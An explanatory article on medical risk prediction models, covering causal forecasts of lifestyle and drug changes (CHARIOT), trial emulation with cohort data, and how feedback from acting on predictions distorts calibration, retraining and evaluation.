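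A developer could avoid the problem more simply by leaving blood pressure out, but the forecast might then become much less accurate. Keeping the old reading has drawbacks too. More than a third of the people already on these drugs had no reading from before treatment, so Sperrin and colleagues had to estimate the missing ones statistically. The forecast also doesn't depend on how well the drugs worked, so Jane would get the same 13.0% if her blood pressure fell only to 135. The method becomes unmanageable when a change acts through many measurements. For exercise, a developer would need each user's weight, heart rate, blood pressure and cholesterol from before they started.

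### Many possible changes at once

In the Modifiable Risk Factor Model, the developer fixes the weights of blood pressure, BMI and non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus the "good" kind) to match their causal effects. Anything that changes one of these measurements also changes the forecast, so the developer doesn't have to add a separate weight for each drug or diet.

These weights must not include the same effect twice. Sperrin and colleagues started from trials in which each extra mmol/L of non-HDL cholesterol multiplied the hazard by 1.222. Part of that effect comes through blood pressure, which rises by about 0.27 mmHg per mmol/L and so multiplies the hazard by 1.007. Dividing 1.222 by 1.007 leaves a direct effect of 1.214. The other direct effects are 1.025 for each mmHg of blood pressure and 1.022 for each unit of BMI.

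To forecast the effect of a statin, the model assumes that the drug lowers non-HDL cholesterol by 1.33 mmol/L and blood pressure by 2.6 mmHg, and raises BMI by 0.33. (The paper's main table misprints the blood pressure change as an increase.) Multiplying the three effects gives

0.773 × 0.938 × 1.007 = 0.731

This converts to a relative risk of 0.748, almost exactly the 0.75 found in reviews of statin trials. The agreement supports the arithmetic but is weaker evidence for the method, because the cholesterol effect itself comes largely from statin trials. The results agreed less well for blood pressure drugs. Trials found a relative risk of 0.64 for stroke, while estimates based on the drugs' effect on blood pressure ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how far the drugs lower it. Sperrin and colleagues therefore ask the user to state a target blood pressure instead of offering "take blood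 pressure drugs" as an option.

Fixing these weights made the forecasts worse. The integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.005 for women and 0.006 for men, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary Cox model. A gap of half a percentage point matters here because the median age was about 35, so most people's risk was very low. For a tenth of the women, the gap was at least 1.4 points. The C-index hardly changed, at 0.868 for women compared with 0.869 for the ordinary model. Fixing the blood pressure weight alone caused most of the worsening.

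### Keeping the forecast separate from the effect

The Two-Component Model recovers the accuracy by using each kind of knowledge for a different job. At the first visit, an ordinary prediction model, with every weight free to fit the data, estimates the risk if the person carries on as before. After that, the model applies causal effects only to changes since that visit:

risk = 1 − exp(−H × HR₁ × HR₂ × …)

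Here H is the cumulative hazard from the ordinary model, which holds blood pressure, BMI and cholesterol at their first-visit values but updates facts such as age. Each HR is the hazard ratio for one change.

Jane's risk at her first visit is 16.9%, so her cumulative hazard, H, is 0.185. Suppose she comes back having lost five units of BMI and 1 mmol/L of non-HDL cholesterol, with her blood pressure unchanged. The two effects multiply to 0.741, which lowers H to 0.137 and her risk to 12.8%. If the doctor then adds the effect of drugs that bring her blood pressure down to 130, her predicted risk is 10.2%.

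The calibration index was 0.001 for both sexes, as good as the ordinary model's. The forecasts for Jane differ noticeably between the two models that can handle many changes.

| Jane's ten-year risk | Modifiable Risk Factor Model | Two-Component Model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.7% | 16.9% |
| Statin | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Blood pressure down to 120 | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| All three measurements at healthy levels | 6.9% | 6.2% |

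This approach requires keeping the records from the first visit. If they go missing when Jane changes doctors, or the developer updates the model, her forecasts need a new starting point. Sperrin and colleagues also dislike giving an arbitrary date this special status. A woman who lowered her blood pressure from 140 to 120 the week before her first visit gets a different forecast from one who did so the week after, because the model treats the lower reading as a predictor in the first case and as an effect in the second.

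Good calibration doesn't prove that the models' treatment effects are right. To check forecasts for treatments that patients didn't take, the team compared them with survival times adjusted using the same trial effects that the models contain. Making the drug effects in this adjustment up to 20% larger or smaller barely changed calibration across the whole cohort. Only about 3% of people took a statin at the start and 7% to 8% took blood pressure drugs, so a wrong effect has little influence on the average. Among women already taking a statin, the calibration index was 0.016.

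A 2025 companion paper by Alexander Pate and colleagues describes the development and internal validation of the full cardiovascular tool, CHARIOT. The project aimed to help patients directly. According to the protocol published by CPRD, the research service that supplied the records, many people who have a health check do not fully understand their risk score or find the lifestyle advice too impersonal. The researchers wanted a calculator that could answer questions such as "what if I lost 2 stone?" The University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* project page describes the calculator as a tool embedded in the health record that patients see.

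### Losing weight by diet, drug or illness

In one of the published examples, Jane loses five units of BMI, which is about 13 kg (two stone) for a woman 1.6 metres tall. Sperrin and colleagues assume that losing this weight by dieting would also lower her blood pressure by 3.5 mmHg and her non-HDL cholesterol by 0.52 mmol/L. They give her risk after the diet as 15.2%, but applying their hazard ratios to all three changes gives 12.9%. The published figure is close to the 15.3% that follows from the change in BMI alone, so it seems to leave out the effects on blood pressure and cholesterol.

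The calculation does not take into account how Jane lost the weight. It assumes that two interventions that change a risk factor by the same amount have the same effect on the outcome through that factor, which the team calls a consistency assumption. If a weight-loss drug changes her BMI, blood pressure and cholesterol exactly as the diet does, she gets the same forecast. That would be right only if the drug had no other effect on her heart and arteries. The developer can add a direct effect for anything else the drug does, but needs a trial to estimate its size.

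Suppose instead that she has lost her appetite because of an undiagnosed tumour. Her BMI, blood pressure and cholesterol may all fall, and the model will lower her predicted risk just as it did for the diet, because it treats every change since the first visit as the effect of an intervention. This error might be tolerable for cardiovascular disease, but a mortality model built the same way would lower her predicted risk of dying while her actual risk was rising.

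The method also requires the causal diagram to be right. Sperrin and colleagues assume that diet and exercise act only through blood pressure, BMI and cholesterol, so a year of cycling that left all three unchanged would not lower Jane's predicted risk. Developers can add missing routes only if they know about them. The effects must also multiply without interacting, so that losing weight lowers risk by the same proportion whether or not a person takes statins.

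The effects estimated in the original studies must also hold for the people receiving the forecast, and the studies of weight are the weakest. The direct effect of BMI is estimated from an observational comparison of heavier and lighter people. Its effects on blood pressure and cholesterol are estimated by Mendelian randomisation, which compares people with different gene variants and treats those variants as if they were inherited roughly at random. People who are lighter because of their genes may have been lighter since childhood, so they are a poor guide to what Jane would gain from losing weight at 65.

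Even a perfect trial can give a slightly wrong treatment effect for a model that already accounts for each person's risk. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's hazard, and a trial contains equal numbers of low-risk people, whose cumulative hazard without treatment is 0.1, and high-risk people, whose cumulative hazard is 1. Without treatment, 63.6% of them survive, and with it 77.9% do. The ratio of cumulative hazards between the treated and untreated groups is then about 0.55, but the model should use 0.5. The ratios differ because high-risk people die sooner, especially without treatment, which leaves the untreated survivors healthier on average. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects they used have this bias, which is smaller when few people have the outcome.

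### What the records leave out

Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that lifestyle changes are especially hard to model. Routine medical records seldom show when someone changed their diet or took up exercise, and robust estimates of the effects of such changes are generally unavailable. BMI was also missing for 47% of the men and 36% of the women, and non-HDL cholesterol for 83% of both.

The gap in the records also affects the baseline. The team could adjust for people who started a statin during follow-up, because prescriptions have dates, but not for people who started swimming. Jane's 16.9% is therefore her risk if her prescriptions stay the same and her habits change as much as similar people's habits did. According to the paper, "doing nothing" is harder to define and measure for diet and exercise than for a statin.

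Advice on living longer also needs estimates of how lifestyle changes affect death from all causes, and few trials of lifestyle programmes have measured this precisely. Look AHEAD's hazard ratio of 0.89 after 23 years is one of the better estimates. For someone like its participants with a 30% risk of dying over that period without the programme, the simple formula gives a 27.2% risk with it. The trial's confidence interval gives a range of 25.1% to 29.5%, a reduction of about 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The models of Sperrin and colleagues take each effect as a single number, so they would show the user only the 27.2%. The team suggests a Bayesian version that would include this uncertainty in the forecast.

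### Imitating a trial with cohort data

Where no trial exists, researchers can try to estimate the effect from the cohort. Comparing active with inactive people isn't enough, for the same reasons that a slider is misleading. In a more careful approach, target trial emulation, researchers first describe the trial they would run if they could, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcome would count. They then look in the cohort for people who happened to follow each plan.

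Lin and colleagues did something close to this for smoking. They studied 18,258 people who smoked at their first assessment and had another visit within two years, by which time 2,019 had quit. They compared the people who had quit with those who still smoked, counting follow-up from the later visit. This avoids the error in the earlier example of the useless drug, which looked effective because people had to survive long enough to start it.

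People who quit differ from people who don't, so the team weighted each person by the inverse of their probability of doing what they did. The same method would work in the cohort of 10,000 in which activity had no effect, if the study had recorded the trait that distorted the comparison. Only 20% of people with the trait were active, so each active person with the trait would count five times.

| Group | Died | Weight | Died after weighting |
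|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with the trait | 160 of 400 | 5 | 800 of 2,000 |
| Active, without the trait | 240 of 4,800 | 1.67 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Inactive, with the trait | 640 of 1,600 | 1.25 | 800 of 2,000 |
| Inactive, without the trait | 160 of 3,200 | 2.5 | 400 of 8,000 |

After weighting, 1,200 of 10,000 people (12%) die in each case, and the false nine-point gain disappears. Lin and colleagues also weighted for the chance that a patient returned for a second visit, because those who returned differed noticeably from those who didn't.

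*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that such models should ideally learn from randomised trials, but can use observational data after proper adjustment for confounders. In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe two problems that make this adjustment fail. The first is unrecorded reasons for treatment, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is frail. The second is a lack of overlap, when some kinds of patient always or never get the treatment, so the data contain nobody to compare them with. Both problems are likely with habits. A cohort seldom records why someone stopped exercising, and people with severe heart failure almost never take up running.

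Sperrin and colleagues got badly wrong results when they used the patient records behind CHARIOT to estimate the effect of staying on a statin, which trials have already established. They censored people who started or stopped the drug and weighted the rest to compensate. In their analysis, statins appeared to raise the risk of cardiovascular disease in the first year by about 80%. In the ten-year estimate, one person had a weight of more than 800 million. The 9.5 million people in the untreated group provided about as much information as a single person would have. The team then kept only people who had a realistic chance of either taking or not taking the drug, of continuing with whichever they did, and of staying under observation. The ten-year relative risk was still between 1.05 and 1.28, when it should have been about 0.75.

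The enormous weights were already a reason to doubt the estimate, and the trials showed that it also had the wrong direction. Researchers emulating a trial of exercise or diet can check for extreme weights too, but they usually have no trial result to compare with. They can at least check first that their method reproduces a known result in the same data. They also need a cohort that recorded the habit at least twice, because data on exercise from the baseline visit alone can't show who took it up later.

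## What happens to the predictions once people act on them

Unlike the cohort members whose records researchers used to build the model, people who use an app or a clinic's risk score see their own predictions. Some follow the resulting advice, which may lower their risk of death. Developers then use data on who died and who survived to test the model and train its replacement. This feedback can make a useful model look inaccurate and a harmful one look accurate.

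### Advice that works makes the forecast look wrong

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 2,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients a 20% risk of dying within ten years and the other 8,000 a 5% risk. The clinic offers coaching to the high-risk group, and the coaching lowers their risk to 15%.

| | Deaths forecast | Deaths that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 high-risk patients, coached | 400 | 300 |
| 8,000 low-risk patients, not coached | 400 | 400 |

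The coaching prevented 100 deaths, so the model now overestimates deaths in the high-risk group by a third. Its AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.62, because the two groups' risks are closer together. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that successful use of prognostic models would make them less accurate in this way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that this happens because the developers built the model from data collected before anyone acted on its predictions.

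Falling death rates in the general population would also produce fewer deaths than the model predicted. A developer who attributed the shortfall to them and rescaled the baseline hazard would lower the low-risk forecast from 5% to about 4.4%, although those patients' risk had not changed. The high-risk forecast would fall to about 17.7%, which matches neither high-risk patients' risk with coaching nor their risk without it.

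### Retraining on outcomes that advice has changed

Refitting the model causes a different problem. The new version predicts a 15% risk for the high-risk group. If the clinic offers coaching only to people with a risk of at least 18%, nobody qualifies any more. The coaching stops, the group's risk goes back up to 20%, and the next refit makes the group eligible again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive" updating and compare it to flu vaccination. If vaccination makes flu rare, a new risk assessment could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine. They also studied what happens when the amount of help rises smoothly with the forecast. A simple version of their model is

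next forecast = 20% − k × current forecast

If a person's risk without help is 20%, help might remove k percentage points of risk for each point of the forecast. Each new forecast is then the risk that remains after people act on the last one. If k is 0.5, successive forecasts are 20%, 10%, 15% and 12.5%, and they settle at 13.3%. If k is 1, they keep alternating between 20% and 0%. Liley and colleagues proved that, in general, forecasts settle when the response to them is weak and alternate between two values when it is strong enough.

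Forecasts that settle also cause problems. The 13.3% forecast is accurate for people who get the help it triggers, but a patient could easily mistake it for the risk without help, which is still 20%. Liley and colleagues also show that acting on the settled forecasts doesn't generally prevent the most harm for a given budget. They assume that each round involves new people and that the effects of earlier help have worn off, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

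Retraining can also hide the danger of a habit. In one of their examples, doctors take patients off a drug because a score shows that it raises the risk of emergency admission. A new model fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions then underestimates the drug's danger. A retrained mortality model would underestimate the danger of smoking in the same way if many people who smoked at their check-up quit because of advice based on the earlier model's predictions.

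Records of past advice also cause problems. Suppose the clinic's next model includes "referred for coaching" as an input, and 15% of referred patients died, compared with 5% of the others. Considered on its own, a referral would triple the predicted risk, even though coaching lowered the patients' actual risk. Jane's blood pressure drugs raised her forecast for the same reason. A referral also carries some of the old model's forecast into the new one. If the old model used neighbourhood deprivation to decide whom to refer, the referral still contains some of that information even when the new model leaves deprivation out.

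### A harmful model that keeps looking accurate

A service may also use a forecast to withhold help from people it expects to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), the main analysis of this case, gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer unnecessary radiotherapy. It treats only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC stays high.

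The same could happen with exercise. Suppose a scheme for older people refers everyone to a supervised class. It then loses funding and reserves the places for people who a mortality model predicts will survive the next five years, on the theory that they have the most to gain.

| | Deaths when everyone is referred | Deaths when only fitter people are referred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fitter people | 100 | 100 |
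| 1,000 frailer people | 300 | 400 |

The new policy causes 100 extra deaths, and the AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more. A retrained model will predict a 40% risk for frail people instead of 30%, which seems to justify excluding them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, it may exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO could improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because none of them would receive it.

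*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prophecy can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. Some of the frail people not referred to the exercise scheme would have died anyway, but nobody can tell which. After a few years, the data would contain no frail people who had been referred, leaving the causal methods described earlier without a comparison group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when the AUC rises after a model comes into use. They assume that the model sorts people into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of people stays the same. They also assume that either everyone or nobody is treated before the model is used, and only one group is treated afterwards. The treatment therefore changes for only one group, and the AUC rises if that group's risk moves away from the other group's and falls if it moves closer.

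| Who got help before | Who gets help now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk people only | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Low-risk people only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk people only | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | High-risk people only | Harm | Benefit |

The exercise scheme is in the first row of the table, and the clinic's coaching is in the last. In simulations, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme. The table is too simple to apply directly to most lifestyle advice, since some people receive advice before any model exists and mortality models use many inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking, after the fact, whether a model that was never properly evaluated did harm.

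They also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after it comes into use has not changed any group's risk. If the model is calibrated on the old data, its forecast for each group equals that group's risk under the old treatment. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast equals the risk under the new treatment. The two risks must therefore be the same, so either the group's treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the group's risk.

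In the exercise scheme, the model predicted a 30% risk for frail people and 40% died, so checking calibration would reveal the harm that was not visible in the AUC. But recalibrating the model would then remove the evidence. The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes. If death rates fall for other reasons, the fall can offset the harm and leave the model looking calibrated. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so a programme could relieve depression without affecting the calibration of a mortality forecast.

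Standard monitoring may miss these problems. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency seems to focus on whether a model's predictions stay accurate rather than whether patients do better.

### When the habit changes and the risk does not

People may also follow advice that has no effect. In the earlier cohort of 10,000, inactive people died more often because of an unrecorded trait, and exercise had no effect on mortality. Suppose 1,000 of the inactive members start exercising because an app tells them to. Their predicted risk falls from 16.7% to 7.7%, but 1,200 members of the cohort still die. If the model is then retrained, the link it finds between exercise and mortality will depend on who followed the advice.

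| Who starts exercising | Risk if inactive | Risk if active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.7% | 7.7% | 9.0 points |
| 1,000 typical inactive people | 16.7% | 9.1% | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 inactive people without the trait | 19.7% | 7.3% | 12.5 points |

If typical inactive people start exercising, the false benefit shrinks each time the model is retrained, because the active group now includes more people with the trait. But if the trait is an illness or a hard life, the people without it are probably the most likely to follow the advice. In that case, the false benefit grows, and advice based on the new model favors exercise more strongly than before.

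Meanwhile, the company could truthfully report that its users' average biological age had fallen, although they were dying at the same rate as before.

### How strong the loop is in practice

How much acting on the predictions changes the death rate depends on how many people see a forecast, how many of them make a lasting change, and how much that change lowers their risk. If half of the people invited to a programme attend, a fifth of those change a habit permanently, and the change cuts their death rate by a fifth, the death rate among everyone invited falls by 2%, which is too small a drop for most calibration checks to detect.

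Cardiovascular risk equations are already part of a much stronger feedback loop, because doctors can respond to a high score with a prescription. Earlier risk scores probably prompted some of the statin prescriptions in the Californian study of PREVENT.

Inter99, a Danish trial, tested whether risk assessment and lifestyle counselling reduce deaths. *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease* (2014) reports the results for 59,616 people aged 30 to 60 in the suburbs of Copenhagen. The researchers invited 11,629 of them, chosen at random, to up to four rounds of screening and counselling over five years. *The relationship between changes in health behaviour and initiation of lipid-lowering* explains that a computer program calculated each participant's ten-year risk of heart disease. Everyone with unhealthy habits received personal advice, and those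 at high risk could also attend six group sessions.

After ten years, the invited group's hazard ratio was 1.03 for heart disease (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.13) and 1.00 for death from any cause (0.91 to 1.09). Only 52.4% of those invited took part, and few joined the group sessions or kept attending them. The death rate among everyone invited could have been up to 9% lower within the confidence interval. If all of that benefit went to the people who attended, their death rate would have fallen by about 17%, or more if they were healthier to begin with. Offering a forecast and advice to a whole population may therefore have little effect on how many people die, though counselling could still help those who take it up.

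People who attended Inter99 had lower mortality, and *Is self-selection the main driver of positive interpretations of general health checks?* (2015) tested whether this was because healthier people chose to come. The trial's overall result suggests that it was. If the invited group as a whole died at the same rate as the control group and the participants died less often, the people who declined must have died more often. The invitation is unlikely to have harmed them, so they were probably less healthy to begin with.

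A programme without a randomised comparison can look far more effective than it is. In Harjavalta, Finland, a health centre sent a risk-factor survey to 2,856 people aged 45 to 70 and offered counselling to those with at least one risk factor. According to *The feasibility and outcome of a community-based primary prevention program*, the 1,465 people who received counselling had a hazard ratio for death of 0.44 over 13 years compared with those who did not. But people who never answered the survey died at twice the rate of participants, and the analysis adjusted only for age and sex. Comparing an app's active users with people who had deleted it would have the same problem.

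The Million Hearts trial in the United States randomised health-care organisations and paid some of them to assess and reduce their patients' cardiovascular risk. The review *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy* reports fewer first heart attacks and strokes in the paid group but no effect among high-risk patients. A third of the organisations did not supply risk estimates, and only about half of the patients in the paid group used the screening tool, so the trial was a weak test of the estimates.

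Other trials have measured whether people change their habits after learning their risk. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) pooled 18 trials in which some participants received a personal risk estimate based on their DNA. These estimates had no significant effect on smoking, diet or physical activity. The odds ratio for quitting smoking was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.35, so the trials could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Most of the trials relied on participants' own reports, and the reviewers rated the evidence mostly low quality.

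An app that lowers a user's biological age when they enter a healthier habit might motivate people more than a genetic test does, because people can't change their genes. But Hollands and colleagues also cite reviews that found that telling people the results of many other biological tests had no consistent effect on behaviour. Any change also has to last, and Baumann, Toft and colleagues (2015) note in *The long-term effect of screening and lifestyle counseling* that little is known about whether people keep up better habits once a programme ends.

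If lifestyle advice has little effect on deaths, it will also do little to distort the death data used for retraining. It can still distort the inputs a lot, because people can change their answers, or a habit that doesn't affect mortality, without changing their risk. Predictions also take longer to affect the retraining data when they are ten-year forecasts, while a hospital model that predicts deaths within 30 days can go through many rounds of prediction and retraining in ten years.

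### Measuring the effect after release

Comparing death rates before and after a model's release is unreliable because treatments and other policies change over the same years. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, can use the model, and researchers compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. The trial randomises doctors instead of patients because a doctor who uses the model for some patients may start to treat the others differently. But patients of the same doctor tend to be alike, so a trial with m patients per doctor and a correlation ρ between their outcomes needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises patients individually. With 200 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.01, that is about three times as many.

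An app company can randomise individual users instead. To test whether the forecast itself helps, it would give both groups the same tips and show the forecast to only one. Detecting an effect on mortality would still take thousands of deaths, as in the exercise trials. Measuring how many users quit smoking would give an answer sooner, and it is a useful substitute because there is strong evidence that quitting lowers mortality.

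After a trial ends, a model in continuous use still needs new training data that its own advice has not affected. Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out group, a random sample of people for whom nobody calculates a score. The outcomes in this group show the risk without model-guided advice, and comparing them with everyone else's shows whether the advice works. This group differs from the held-out participants used to test Delphi-2M, whose forecasts no one had acted on.

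If the model is useful, people in the hold-out group are worse off without it. Suppose the group has 5,000 people with an average ten-year risk of death of 8%. About 400 of them will die within ten years, which is enough deaths to rescale the model's baseline hazard but not to re-estimate all of its weights. If model-guided advice would have lowered the average risk to 7.5%, it would have prevented 25 of those deaths. People in the group can still receive ordinary care and advice to stop smoking, and while nobody knows whether the forecasts help, going without them may do no harm.

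*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This way, no one has to be denied a forecast, but there is less data to learn from. The people whose outcomes keep full weight may also be unusual, such as patients whose doctors had a reason to ignore the score.

Where a trial isn't practical, researchers can estimate the effect of the advice by comparing outcomes for people just below and just above the risk threshold that triggers it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a clinic refers everyone with a risk of at least 10% to a prevention programme, people at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical except that only the second group gets the referral.

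The method normally requires a fixed model and threshold. When a clinic updates either using earlier patients' outcomes, the same person might score 9% in March and 11% in June, and one patient's treatment can affect whether a later patient gets treated. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* by calculating the scores each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold. They use these scores to predict each patient's outcome with and without the referral, then average the difference among patients close to the current threshold.

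The method was tested on simulated patients based on a US health survey, using the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular risk. In one simulation, the programme had room for 30% of patients. The referral threshold started at 10% and adjusted every 100 patients to fit that limit, until it settled at about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a prevention visit by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. It was less accurate in a simulation of cardiovascular events in which the clinic kept recalibrating the model, where it estimated a difference of 13.2 points and the true figure was 9.0.

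Three thousand patients may be enough to study attendance or cholesterol, but not deaths. The estimate applies only to people near the threshold, and it measures the effect of a referral whether or not they follow it up. The method fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they fall on, for example by understating how much they drink. Most lifestyle apps have no threshold, because they give tips to every user. A company could create one by offering something extra, such as calls from a coach, only to users above a set risk.
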